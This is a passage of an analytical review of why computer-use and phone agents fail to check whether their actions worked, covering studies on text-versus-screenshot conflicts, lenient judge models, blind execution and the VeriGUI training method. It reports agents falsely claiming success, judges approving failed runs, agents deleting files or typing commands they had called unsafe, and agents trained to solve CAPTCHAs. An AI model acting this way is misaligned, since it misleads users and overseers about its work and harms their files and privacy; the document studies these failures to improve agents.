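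Two of these models, both called DreamDojo, also had versions trained further on humanoid robot data, mainly successful demonstrations. For the 2-billion-parameter model, this training raised the completion rate on ordinary tasks from 14% to 92% but lowered the share of failures that the video showed correctly from 48.7% to 23.1%. For the 14-billion-parameter model, completion rose from 18% to 92%, but the share of failures shown correctly stayed at 12.8%.

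The further training is an intervention, so this is more than a correlation. But the training changed the robot and the tasks as well as the proportion of successes. The smaller model could hardly complete a task beforehand, so some of its "correct" failures may have been luck. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks and include failures in the training data of only one copy.

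### Text that outlasts the pictures

Many harnesses, including OpenWebRL's, discard old screenshots but keep the text. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar computer-use agent, which keeps a limited number of recent screenshots and a longer text record of actions and results. After a click fails silently, the model's input may therefore contain its plan to click Apply, the click instruction and a success message, but only one screenshot showing that the click failed.

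Models can follow text even when they read the picture correctly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, gave models a screenshot together with a text description of the page's structure, which many harnesses supply. They then changed one value in the text. In one case, a highlighted control read "Reservations" on the screen and "Budget Truck" in the text, and the model had to choose which of the two the page showed. To rule out poor eyesight, the researchers calculated

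$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{items answered from the false text, though read correctly from the picture alone}}{\text{all items read correctly from the picture alone}}$$

On 120 items from websites, the gap ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 across seven models, with GPT-5.4 at 0.51. Two people who received the same kind of material followed the false text 3% of the time. In a test of one open model's internals, blanking out the words of the false value made the model switch back to the screen in 63% of the cases where it had followed the text. Blanking out the same amount of random text had that effect in 3%.

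Ordinary websites create conflicts between a page's text and its screenshot by themselves. If the harness captures the text just before a clock or price ticker updates and takes the screenshot just after, the text is already out of date. In 42 cases of this kind, four open models followed the outdated text between 38% and 88% of the time.

This is causal evidence, but it concerns descriptions of the page rather than records of past actions. A model would probably treat "click on Apply succeeded" the same way, although the experiment doesn't show it. *Don't Act Blindly* comes closer by giving a model an unchanged screen and a history stating that the agent carried out the action. Even the paper's own models, trained on such cases, chose a correct recovery only about half the time. The test has no comparison that keeps the same screen but removes that statement from the history, so it can't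 show how many of the errors the statement caused.

An agent can also keep a false belief after the text that caused it is gone. In short tasks on MiniWoB++, Zhang and colleagues falsified the text only at the first step and gave the agent accurate text afterwards. When the task needed two or more steps and the first click had followed the false text, three open models recovered in at most 3% of the runs. Some of those clicks may have made the task impossible to complete, so the failed runs may include some in which the model noticed the error but couldn't fix it.

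Relying on text is often sensible. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the relevant part of the screenshot but left the text accurate, two models gave the right value in 95% and 100% of cases. In shorter training runs with OpenWebRL, removing the harness's messages lowered success on three benchmarks by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points, and removing the model's earlier reasoning lowered it by 8.6 to 23.7 points. An agent that learned to ignore text would do worse overall, so developers need a narrower fix.

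Instructing a model to prioritize the screenshot helps only partly. It cut GPT-5.4's gap from 0.51 to 0.05 when the model only had to answer questions about the page. A similar instruction barely helped open models that had to click by choosing an item from the text list, because they had to return to the false text to act. Two agents that gave screen coordinates followed the false text in only 2% to 7% of cases. How often an agent makes this mistake therefore depends on both the model and how the harness makes it name its targets.

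### Seeing what an action changed

To check an action, a model has to know what the action should have done and see what it did. Models in 2024 were poor at predicting what an action would do. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave four models a web page in text form and the action that a person had taken on it. The models had to choose which of two pages came next, the real one or a similar page from the same run. On average they were right 54.75% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

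The same study showed that information about the outcomes of actions improves decisions. GPT-4o picked the correct action from ten candidates 53% of the time when given only the current page, and 73% when also given the page to which each action would lead. The experiment tested choosing an action rather than detecting that one has failed.

Those models are several generations old, and researchers have since found better ways to train prediction. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trains a model on 30,920 pairs of pages, each reached by taking two different actions from the same starting point. The model describes what one of the actions will lead to. A second model is given only this description and the two pages, and the first model earns a reward if the second picks the page that the action led to. A description like "The page will update" fits both pages, so it doesn't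 help the second model choose. Agents that used the trained model's predictions to choose their actions completed more tasks on WebArena-Lite.

An agent is more likely to notice that an action failed if it expects a specific result. For example, if it applies a price filter and expects every product on the list to cost less than $50, a single product at $80 would show that the filter had failed. If it expected only that "the results will change", almost any new list would seem to confirm success.

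More recent models still have trouble seeing what changed between screenshots. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on recordings of people doing office work on Linux computers. In one test, the models had to put three shuffled screenshots in order and decide whether one of them came from a different recording. The best score was 65.1%, while guessing would give about 8%. Setting the models to reason for longer changed the scores by at most 4.5 points.

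In the other test, the models saw the screen before and after a single action and had to name the action. Pillai and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The best models scored 0.96 on clicks, about 0.75 on drags and 0.66 on key commands. No model identified the exact key combination more than 46.4% of the time.

Neither test covers whether an action took effect. Human reviewers kept 1,550 of 2,732 screenshot pairs, removing those in which the second screenshot didn't clearly show the action's result, so the benchmark contains few silent failures. Such failures may be easier to recognise than an exact key combination, since a click that does nothing often leaves two identical screenshots, but this is harder when a successful click also changes almost nothing, such as one that puts the cursor in a search box.

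An agent that keeps only the latest screenshot also can't directly compare the screen before and after an action. *ProBench* (2025), a benchmark for phone agents, gives a model the screens before and after a click side by side and has it write "Invalid click" if nothing changed.

The link between weak perception and unchecked actions remains unproven. If poor perception were the main obstacle, models that struggle with these tests should also do badly as agents. But the open model Holo 3.1 reportedly scores 80.4% on OSWorld, close to Claude Sonnet 5's 81.2%, even though it averaged 0.54 across the five kinds when naming actions in *Desktop-Delta Bench* and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.75. Evidently, a model can complete many tasks without being good at identifying what a single action did.

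### Judging too kindly

A model may also see the result of a failed action and still judge the action a success. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls this tendency agreement bias.

The researchers collected about 1,300 runs by two agents. One agent had worked on VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that often involve images, and the other on OSWorld. Fourteen judges, each a model in a particular setting, received the full sequence of screenshots and actions and labelled each run a success, a partial success or a failure. The researchers compared these labels with the results of the benchmarks' scripts, which can inspect the actual state of the website or computer.

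The judges approved 80% to 96% of the successful runs but caught only 34% to 78% of the failed ones. In one shopping task, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product and put the first result in the cart. The judge approved the run, although the agent had not sorted the results by price or checked out.

The bias persisted across 28 differently worded scoring forms and under majority voting among several answers from the same model. Asking a judge to reason before answering helped little, because it often wrote a justification for the flawed run. The bias also appeared when the judge and the agent came from different model families, so it isn't just a preference for a model's own work.

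Andrade and colleagues' remedy, self-grounded verification, has the judge state its criteria before it sees the run. In the first call, the judge receives only the task and the starting screenshot, and writes down what good behaviour would involve. In the second, it judges the run using these criteria. The table shows the effect on four of the judges.

| Judge | Failed runs caught: usual method | Failed runs caught: criteria first | Successful runs approved: usual method | Successful runs approved: criteria first |
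|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

Judges that stated their criteria before giving a verdict rejected a few more of the runs that the benchmark scripts counted as successful. Some of those rejections are defensible, because the scripts accept an agent that buys the first product in the list when it happens to be the cheapest.

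The same judges assessed the same runs with both methods, so the improvement is causal evidence about how they reach a verdict. They could produce useful standards but did not apply them well when they saw the run first. The reason is less clear. Andrade and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings leads models to confuse what is true with what pleases the rater, but they don't test this.

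Judging a complete run is a different task from checking an action the agent has just taken, so these rates don't carry over directly to single actions. *Don't Act Blindly* uses a similar remedy for single actions. The model writes down the effect it expects before it sees the new screenshot, which makes it harder to adjust the expectation to whatever appears.

Lenient judges can also spoil training data, since many developers use them to select successful runs for models to imitate. The OSWorld agent in the study succeeded on 22% of its tasks. A judge that reasoned before answering approved 97% of its successful runs and 37% of its failed ones. Out of 1,000 runs, this judge would approve about 213 successes and 289 failures, so 57% of the runs it selected would be failures. When the criteria came first, it approved 92% of the successes and 19% of the failures, which would lower that share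 to 42%. A model trained on these runs learns from some agents that stopped too early or claimed a success they had not achieved.

### How to act and whether to act

Agents may also focus on how to carry out the next action and neglect whether to take it. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 desktop tasks with a hidden problem. Some tasks lack information the agent needs, and others are harmful in context or impossible. One task is to run "a script" that tidies up a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often picked one by its name without reading it and so deleted all the files.

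On average, the models showed an intention to go ahead blindly in 80.8% of the tasks and carried it out in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of such intentions, at 63.3%. Shayegani and colleagues designed and refined the tasks to provoke this behavior, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it occurs in everyday use.

Researchers who read the runs found a pattern they call execution-first bias. In one example, GPT-4.1 had opened a text file that contained a death threat. In a single response, it mentioned the threat, planned where to click and which keyboard shortcuts to use, and gave the commands to click in the text, select everything and copy it. It chained these actions with fixed pauses of 0.3 seconds and took no new screenshot between them. Its reasoning dealt only with how to carry out the actions.

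The researchers identified this bias from examples and didn't count how often it occurs. In a related experiment, they added an instruction to pause before each step and reflect on the context and past actions. The rate of blind intentions fell from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4, but rose slightly for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. What an agent attends to can therefore change what it does, at least in capable models.

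Attention isn't the whole explanation, however. In another run, o4-mini wrote that a command would open private files to everyone, recommended a safer one, and then typed the unsafe command anyway. BLIND-ACT is also about whether an agent should act at all, not whether its last click worked. Execution-first bias applies to unchecked clicks only by analogy, in that an agent busy with the next click has little reason to think about the previous one.

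### Chaining without a bias

If chaining is simply a good policy, none of these explanations is needed. Most clicks work, and checking the screen is slow. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that typical phone agents take more than 20 seconds per step and that one faster design takes 4.3 seconds. OpenWebRL's interface encourages short chains, so a model that sends them is using it as intended. Whether chaining is worthwhile depends on how slow checking is and how much harm an unnoticed mistake would do.

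Even an unchanged screen can be weak evidence of failure. Suppose that 95% of clicks work, that a working click leaves the screen looking the same 10% of the time, and that a failed click does so 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a click worked although the screen looks the same is

$$P(\text{worked} \mid \text{no change}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90} \approx 0.68$$

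An agent that carries on when the screen hasn't changed would be right about two times in three, but the probability depends on the action. A working click on Apply should nearly always change the list of results. If such a click leaves the screen unchanged only 1% of the time, the probability that it worked falls to about 17% when the agent sees no change. A sensible agent would stop after clicking Apply if nothing changed, but carry on after clicking into a search box.

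This reading explains well why agents don't check the screen. The agent in Vardanyan's shopping run grouped its actions only after it knew what to buy, which doesn't suggest a fixed belief that actions always work.

The same explanation doesn't explain well why agents fail to check. Once the harness has sent a screenshot, most of the work of looking is already done, and comparing it with the intended result takes a sentence or two. Agents that received a new screenshot after every click still clicked the same spot four or more times. The agent in the dentist run read the name of the wrong town and explained it away.

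An experiment on a self-hosted website could test whether an agent chains actions as a policy or because it assumes they will succeed. Researchers would make a known share of clicks fail silently, say one in 50 in some runs and one in five in others, and let the agent encounter a few of these failures early on. If chaining is a policy, the agent should send shorter chains where failures are common or where it can't undo an action. If it simply assumes success, its chains should stay about the same length in all these conditions.

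A more telling test would use a click that has visibly failed. The harness would automatically give the agent a new screenshot, so that checking took no extra effort, and record whether the agent carried on as if the click had worked. The researchers would then show the same model the screens from before and after the click, outside the run, and ask whether the click had taken effect. If the model answers correctly but had carried on during the run, neither the effort of checking nor an inability to read the screen can explain the mistake, and a bias towards assuming success becomes the most likely explanation. If the model misses the failure in both settings, it can't recognise it, and more reminders to check won't help.

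## Training a model to judge its last action before the next one

Reminders can't help a model that doesn't recognise a failed action, but training might. *Don't Act Blindly*, published in April 2026 by researchers at Baidu and Beijing University of Technology, describes one attempt. Its method, VeriGUI, trains a model to give a verdict on its last action before choosing the next one. The researchers trained VeriGUI-3B and VeriGUI-7B from the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, Alibaba's open vision-language model.

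### Four parts in every response

At each step, the model receives the task, a screenshot, a list of earlier actions, and a note of its last action with the effect it expected. Its response has four parts in a fixed order:

1. Reasoning, which begins by comparing the screen with the expected effect
2. A verdict on the last action, either SUCCESS or NO_CHANGE
3. The next action
4. The effect the model expects from that action

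At the first step there is no earlier effect to test, so the verdict is SUCCESS by default.

In one published example, a user wants to play a track called "Slipping into Relaxed Sleep" in an audio app. The agent has just waited five seconds, predicting that the track would appear and start by itself. The new screenshot still shows the search page. The model writes that the track did not appear because the app needed input, gives the verdict NO_CHANGE, and types the title into the search box. It then predicts that the track will appear with playback controls.

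A language model generates text from left to right, so putting the verdict before the action lets the action depend on the verdict.

The examples include only the current screenshot, so the model can judge the last action only as precisely as the written prediction allows. In another example, the agent looks up a bus route from Eastwood to Chatswood, two suburbs of Sydney. After one click, it expects that "a map view or route options may appear", which would also fit a route between two other places. After the next click, it expects a list of bus directions from Eastwood to Chatswood, which would rule out a page showing the wrong route.

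### Failures made from successful recordings

The training data comes from AndroidControl, whose phone recordings never show the result of a mistaken tap. VeriGUI therefore assumes that such a tap would have changed nothing.

Each failure example pairs the screen from before an action with a plausible wrong action written by GPT-4o. The history lists the wrong action as if the agent had carried it out, but the screen shows no effect from it. The model learns to respond with a diagnosis, the verdict NO_CHANGE and a corrected action. GPT-4o also wrote the expected effects and the reasoning.

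| Invented mistake | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| A tap slightly off its target | 30% |
| The wrong type of action, such as a long press instead of a tap | 25% |
| A tap on the wrong element | 20% |
| Waiting when the app needs input | 15% |
| A tap on an empty area | 10% |

The training data was 30% failures of this kind and 70% ordinary steps, in which the last action worked and the right verdict was SUCCESS. The researchers first trained the model to imitate the responses through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trained it on the same inputs with GRPO, using groups of six responses. The two stages took about 12 and 20 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. Neither stage needed a live phone, because the researchers already knew the right verdict for every input.

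With this recipe, a model could partly learn to spot bad actions in the history instead of missing effects on the screen. According to the paper's appendix, the action in the history is always wrong in the failures and always right in the ordinary steps. The data therefore contains no correct taps that the phone ignored, as can happen with a slow network or a frozen page. Researchers could test for this weakness by pairing correct actions with unchanged screens.

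### Rewards for the right verdict

During GRPO, each response earns the reward

$$R = R_{\text{act}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{eff}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{ver}}$$

The action reward $R_{\text{act}}$ is 1 if the next action matches the correct one and −1 if it doesn't. The effect reward $R_{\text{eff}}$ is zero if the action is wrong. Otherwise, it measures how closely the model's expected effect resembles the one GPT-4o wrote, using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The verification reward $R_{\text{ver}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict, −0.5 for NO_CHANGE after an action that worked, and −2 for SUCCESS after an action that failed.

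Suppose an agent tries to tap "Add to cart" but misses the button. One response gives the verdict NO_CHANGE, taps the button correctly and describes the expected effect well enough to score 0.9. Its reward is 1 + 0.45 + 0.5 = 1.95. Another response claims success and tries to check out, for a reward of −1 + 0 − 1 = −2.

Suppose instead that the tap had worked. A response that recognises this and takes the correct next action, again with an effect score of 0.9, earns 1.95. A response that reports NO_CHANGE and taps "Add to cart" again earns −1 + 0 − 0.25 = −1.25. The reward penalises a false claim of success more heavily than a false report of no change, even though both responses choose a wrong action.

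The penalties determine how sure the model should be before it claims success. Let $p$ be its estimate of the probability that the last action worked. The expected verification rewards are

$$\text{SUCCESS: } p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

$$\text{NO\_CHANGE: } -0.5p + (1-p) = 1 - 1.5p$$

Claiming success is the better choice when $3p - 2 > 1 - 1.5p$, which means $p > 2/3$. This threshold is higher than the one half that equal penalties would give, but it is still mild. To raise it to 90% without changing the penalty for a missed success, the researchers would have to set the penalty for a false claim at 12.5.

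The training data mix is just above the threshold. A model that ignored the screen and always claimed success would be right 70% of the time and earn an average verification reward of 0.1, while one that always answered NO_CHANGE would earn −0.05. Always claiming success is therefore still the best strategy for a model that ignores the screen, but a model that reads the screen correctly can earn 1.

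The threshold for claiming success also falls if the next action depends on the verdict. With the total rewards from the shopping example, it drops to a probability of about 55% if a right verdict always leads to the right action and a wrong verdict always leads to a wrong one.

GRPO weakens the asymmetry further. All six responses in a group share one input, in which the last action either worked or failed, so only one of the two penalties can apply. If the responses differ only in their verdicts, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. With four right verdicts and two wrong ones, each right verdict gets an advantage of about 0.71 and each wrong one about −1.41, whether the penalty is 0.5 or 2. A heavier penalty matters only when the actions or expected effects vary too. The researchers did not train a version with equal penalties, so it's unclear whether the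 asymmetry helps.

### What each stage contributed

The researchers measured recovery on test cases built like the training failures, with an old screen and a history that contains a wrong action. Loop Rate is the share of cases in which the agent repeats the failed action. Recovery Success Rate is the share in which it takes the correct action. The table also includes step success, the share of ordinary steps on which the agent chooses the right action.

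| Training of the 3B model | Loop Rate | Recovery Success Rate | Step success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 31.2% |
| SFT on successes only | 30.4% | 29.7% | 42.6% |
| SFT with 30% failures | 26.5% | 45.5% | 41.7% |
| SFT with failures, then GRPO | 24.3% | 51.1% | 46.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model much better at choosing actions but worse at recovering from failed ones. Adding failures to the training data raised recovery by almost 16 points but lowered step success by about one point. Both versions used the same base model, so this is good evidence that the composition of the training data affects recovery.

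Step success also provides a baseline for the recovery scores. If the test cases come from screens of ordinary difficulty, a model that ignored the history should recover about as often as it gets an ordinary step right. After training on successes only, recovery was 12.9 points below step success, so the false history hurt performance. Recovery was 3.8 points above step success after training with failures and 4.5 points above after GRPO.

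GRPO thus raised the two scores by similar amounts. Most of its effect on recovery seems to come from the model choosing better actions in general, while most of the improvement in checking comes from the failures in the fine-tuning data. This comparison is rough because the two scores may be calculated from different steps.

The researchers also trained versions with parts of the reward removed:

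| Reward during GRPO | Loop Rate | Recovery Success Rate | Step success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 25.5% | 44.9% | 42.9% |
| Action and verification | 25.4% | 48.1% | 44.2% |
| Action, verification and effect | 24.3% | 51.1% | 46.6% |

With the action reward alone, the model recovered no more often than before GRPO. Adding the verification reward gained 3.2 points and adding the effect reward gained another 3.0, so practice predicting effects seems to help about as much as practice judging them. No version used the effect reward without the verification reward, so it is unclear whether prediction would help on its own.

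The share of failures in the fine-tuning data had a larger effect. With 10% failures, recovery was 30.3%, barely better than with none. It rose to 45.5% with 30% failures. Raising the share to 50% left recovery almost unchanged at 45.4%, but step success fell to 39.2%.

Thirty percent may not suit other agents. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of steps in which a desktop agent reflects on an earlier mistake. The agent completed the most tasks with 10%, and fewer with 30% than with none. The two studies measure different things. Every case in VeriGUI's recovery test contains a failure, so suspicion usually helps there, but in a complete task most actions may have worked, and needless doubt wastes steps.

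VeriGUI's metrics cover only actions and tasks, not the verdicts. It's therefore unclear how often the trained models still falsely report success or judge that a successful action failed, which are the two errors the verification reward penalises.

### Repeating less and recovering more

An agent can stop repeating a failed action without finding the right one. UI-TARS-7B, an open agent from ByteDance, is an example. The last column below assumes that a response can't count as both a repetition and a recovery.

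| Model | Repeated the failed action | Took the correct action | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.5% | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 13.4% | 45.5% | 41.1% |
| VeriGUI-3B | 24.3% | 51.1% | 24.6% |
| VeriGUI-7B | 15.6% | 52.5% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.0% | 21.9% | 67.1% |

VeriGUI-3B has less than half the parameters of UI-TARS-7B but recovered more often, although it also repeated the failed action almost twice as often. Its advantage came mainly from choosing the right type of action in 79.1% of cases, compared with 72.5% for UI-TARS-7B. When the type was right, the two models supplied the right position or text at similar rates, 64.6% for VeriGUI-3B and 62.8% for UI-TARS-7B.

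GPT-5.1 repeated itself least among the five and also recovered least. Its low recovery score doesn't show that it is poor at noticing failures. It matched the recorded action on only 23.1% of ordinary steps, often because its clicks missed the target, so it was unlikely to score well on recovery. The test also accepts only one correct action per case, so if an agent goes back a page and reaches the same place by another route, its first move counts as a failure to recover.

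The comparison favours VeriGUI because its training failures and the test cases were made in the same way from the same collection of recordings. On two other sets of phone recordings, which don't test recovery, VeriGUI-7B and UI-TARS-7B were nearly level. On GUI Odyssey, VeriGUI-7B chose the right action in 52.3% of steps and UI-TARS-7B in 52.0%. In simulated tasks from AITW-Gen, VeriGUI-7B completed 5.5% and UI-TARS-7B 5.9%.

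### How many tasks the scores rest on

The researchers also simulated complete tasks from AndroidControl. A correct action took the agent to the next recorded screen, and a wrong action left it on the same screen. The agent could take up to twice as many steps as the recording. VeriGUI-3B completed 16.7% of these tasks, while the untrained 3-billion-parameter model completed none. VeriGUI-7B completed 23.5%, compared with 10.6% for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model.

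The paper reports that the AndroidControl test set has about 2,500 recordings but doesn't state how many were used to calculate these scores. Many of the scores are 6.7%, 10.0%, 13.3% or 16.7%, which is what 2, 3, 4 and 5 tasks out of 30 would give. Of the 14 nonzero completion scores in the main comparison and the table of training stages, 11 fit this pattern.

The other percentages, including the 23.5%, don't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 30. VeriGUI-3B's 14.5% on medium-length tasks would require at least 55 tasks of that length alone, so the number of tasks may differ between results. If the 16.7% does stand for 5 tasks out of 30, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 34%, and GRPO's improvement from 13.3% to 16.7% is a single task.

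A second score, the share of tasks completed without any wrong action, makes it possible to see how many tasks recovery rescued:

| Model | Completed | Completed without a mistake | Rescued by recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, SFT on successes only | 10.0% | 6.7% | 3.3 points |
| 3B, SFT with failures | 13.3% | 10.0% | 3.3 points |
| VeriGUI-3B | 16.7% | 13.3% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.6% | 6.2% | 4.4 points |
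| VeriGUI-7B | 23.5% | 16.7% | 6.8 points |

At 3 billion parameters, the share of tasks the model saved by recovering from a mistake hardly changed from one stage to the next. The model completed more tasks because it made fewer mistakes. At 7 billion, the trained model saved more tasks through recovery than the untrained model, but the uncertainty about the number of tasks applies here too.

### Results in live environments

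Two further tests used MiniWoB++, a set of small web pages, and AndroidWorld, a set of Android apps. Both environments respond to the agent, and the researchers added no artificial failures.

| Model | AndroidWorld | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 6.1% | 21.2% |
| VeriGUI-3B | 12.6% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.9% | 47.0% |
| UI-S1-7B | 22.7% | 56.6% |
| VeriGUI-7B | 25.1% | 59.7% |

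The gains over the untrained models are large, and live failures are more varied than those in the training data. The researchers conclude that VeriGUI has learned a general habit of checking itself.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that habit, because VeriGUI's training also included thousands of ordinary steps on phones, which would make any model better at operating apps. In the recordings, ordinary fine-tuning alone raised the smaller model's step success by more than 11 points. UI-S1-7B, an agent trained with a different kind of reinforcement learning, came within 3.1 points of VeriGUI-7B on MiniWoB++ and 2.4 points on AndroidWorld, or about three of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks.

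VeriGUI is not compared with a model that goes through the same two stages with only successful steps and only the action reward. If VeriGUI beat that model in the live tests, the extra success would come from the verification training.

### The cost of checking every step

Writing a verdict and an expected effect makes each response longer. The researchers measured the cost on 50 AndroidControl tasks:

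| Model | Tokens per step | Tokens per run | Seconds per step | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 76.3 | 847 | 1.06 | 12.1 |
| VeriGUI-3B | 110.8 | 896 | 1.85 | 15.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.5 | 724 | 1.29 | 11.3 |
| VeriGUI-7B | 117.2 | 712 | 2.40 | 14.6 |

VeriGUI-3B generates 45% more tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per step than its base model. Its runs take fewer steps, about 8 instead of 11, so it generates only 6% more tokens per run. Each run takes 26% more time.

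The researchers attribute the shorter runs to recovery, which ends loops early. Completed tasks can't explain much of the saving. In the simulation, a completed run saves at most half of the permitted steps, and VeriGUI-3B completed about one task in six, so completed tasks should shorten the average run by at most roughly 8%. The measured reduction is 27%. Either some unsuccessful runs stopped before the limit, which saves steps but doesn't help the user, or the timing runs followed different rules.

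### When a failed action changes the screen

In VeriGUI's training data, recovery test and simulated tasks, a failed action always leaves the screen unchanged. *Don't Act Blindly* acknowledges that this leaves out unintended page changes, partly completed transitions and crashes.

The paper defends the assumption partly by attributing 72.3% of failures to timeouts from repeated actions. It cites *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in phone agents. But *MemGUI-Bench* categorizes the causes of only the 343 failures that weren't timeouts, so it doesn't establish that the timeouts came from repetition. Some tasks are also long enough that an agent could run out of time without repeating an action. In one, the agent has to read five reviews of a camera, translate them into French and copy everything into a note.

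Evidence from desktop computers suggests that a minority of agent failures involve actions that leave the screen unchanged. Bu and colleagues collected failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld and had experts identify the mistake behind each failure. Of the 518 labels the experts assigned, 68 (13%) were for actions that changed nothing. A mistake could receive several labels, and some of the 105 labels for badly aimed clicks and drags were probably also for actions that had no effect. Even if all of them were, the two categories would make up only a third of the labels.

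Actions without effect are also among the easier mistakes to recover from. When five agents took over after such a mistake, they completed the task in 42.6% of cases on average, compared with 22.8% after a wrong value or setting and 12.7% after work on the wrong file, slide or cells. VeriGUI therefore trains on a kind of failure that agents already handle comparatively well. Bu and colleagues did not test phones, where results may differ from those on desktops.

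A model can also judge its last action too early. Bu and colleagues found that many mistakes become recognisable only after several more steps, when they are harder to repair. Qwen3-VL-Plus, one of the strongest models they tested, completed 46.1% of tasks when it took control one step after the mistake and 33.5% when it took control five steps after. VeriGUI tests each expected effect once. If it wrongly accepts an action, the examples list that action under "History (Completed)" from then on, and nothing prompts the model to reconsider it.

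The dentist run would have been a hard case for VeriGUI because the search changed the screen but showed dentists in the wrong town. If the agent had expected "a list of dentists", the right verdict under VeriGUI's rule would have been SUCCESS. The agent could have caught the mistake only by expecting dentists near 98011. Even then, it would have had to answer NO_CHANGE for a page that had obviously changed, and its training includes no examples of that.

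Such cases may be more common on real websites than in VeriGUI's tests. A click can update part of a page, open the wrong product or apply the wrong filter. MiniWoB++ is the study's only browser test, and its artificial pages are much simpler than those of a shop or booking site.

VeriGUI also performs one action per step, so its results apply to agents that see the screen after each action but don't check whether the action worked. They don't show whether breaking up chains helps. The method would not be straightforward to combine with chains. An agent that sent three actions at once could write three expected effects, but the first two might no longer be visible in the final screenshot, even if every action had worked.

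## Learning to check from failed attempts and live websites

GPT-4o generated the mistakes used to train VeriGUI, and all of them left the screen unchanged. Several research groups instead train on the many mistakes that agents actually make. Some collect failed runs and add corrections. Others let an agent practise on live websites and reward the runs that succeed.

### A comparison that seems to be missing

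A direct test of chaining would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one to observe and verify after every action and the other to send several actions at once. No published study appears to do this, although a few come close.

The trained agents in *Back to Basics* send one action per step, so their results can't show what chaining would have changed. *Agent Alpha* (2026) describes a computer-use agent that searches through alternative actions. It compares the agent's success on long tasks at different chain lengths, but chain length is set at run time and no model learns to check. VeriGUI learns to check without chaining actions.

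The ReCAP project (2026) trains a model to chain, and also to correct its own failures.

### Corrections written after a failure

In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents*, Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained the ReCAP models on CAPTCHAs. These puzzles have time limits, so the training examples put several actions into one response where necessary. Chen and colleagues consider most agents that send one action per step unsuitable for complex puzzles. They treat chaining as a way to save time and don't discuss whether it makes a model overoptimistic. They also report no version limited to one action per step.

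About 10,000 of Chen and colleagues' training examples are corrections. A student model tries a puzzle, and the system checks the result against the known answer. If the student fails, a larger model receives screenshots from before and after the attempt, the student's reasoning and the correct actions. The larger model writes a diagnosis as if it had found the mistake unaided, and the system adds the correct actions. The researchers caution that reasoning written with access to the answer is training material, not a faithful explanation of a decision.

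The corrections made up about 4% of roughly 230,000 examples. Most of the rest were successful solutions, and some were ordinary interface tasks. The test used 1,000 new puzzles.

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Success | Model calls per successful run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 2.52 |
| Without corrections | 62.9% | 1.60 |
| With corrections | 71.9% | 1.54 |

A gain of nine points on 1,000 puzzles is too large to be chance, and all seven types of puzzle improved. But the paper reports the same figures, 62.9% and 1.60 calls, for the model trained without corrections and for a model trained on half of the puzzle data. The match could be a coincidence, or the paper may report one model twice. If the model without corrections also had fewer solutions to learn from, the corrections explain only part of the gain.

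It's also unclear how much the corrections helped the model learn to recover. Recovering takes extra calls, so if the model recovered more often, the average number of calls per success should rise. It did rise for the two types of distorted-text puzzles, in one case from 1.04 to 1.24 while success rose by almost 17 points. Across all puzzle types, the average fell slightly, which suggests that the model also made better first attempts.

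The model also did not have to look hard for signs of failure. A successful run took about one and a half calls, so one good response usually finished the puzzle. If the harness called the model again, the model could often infer that it had failed. On a shopping site, a new screenshot arrives after every step, whether or not the step worked.

### What a reward for the whole run teaches

OpenWebRL's reinforcement learning relies only on a judge model's verdict on each finished run, with no written corrections. Yang and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate 412 successful runs, then collected about 54,000 live runs on some 2,200 tasks for reinforcement learning.

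| Stage of the 4-billion-parameter model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| After imitation | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |

Yang and colleagues searched the model's responses for phrases that mark particular kinds of reasoning, to see what had changed. Summaries of earlier attempts appeared in 14.5% of steps at the start of reinforcement learning and 21.4% later. Diagnoses of obstacles such as CAPTCHAs rose from 14.2% to 23.7%. The model also more often went through the user's conditions, such as a price limit or a maximum distance, one by one. Steps with these patterns grew much longer, while other steps grew only a little.

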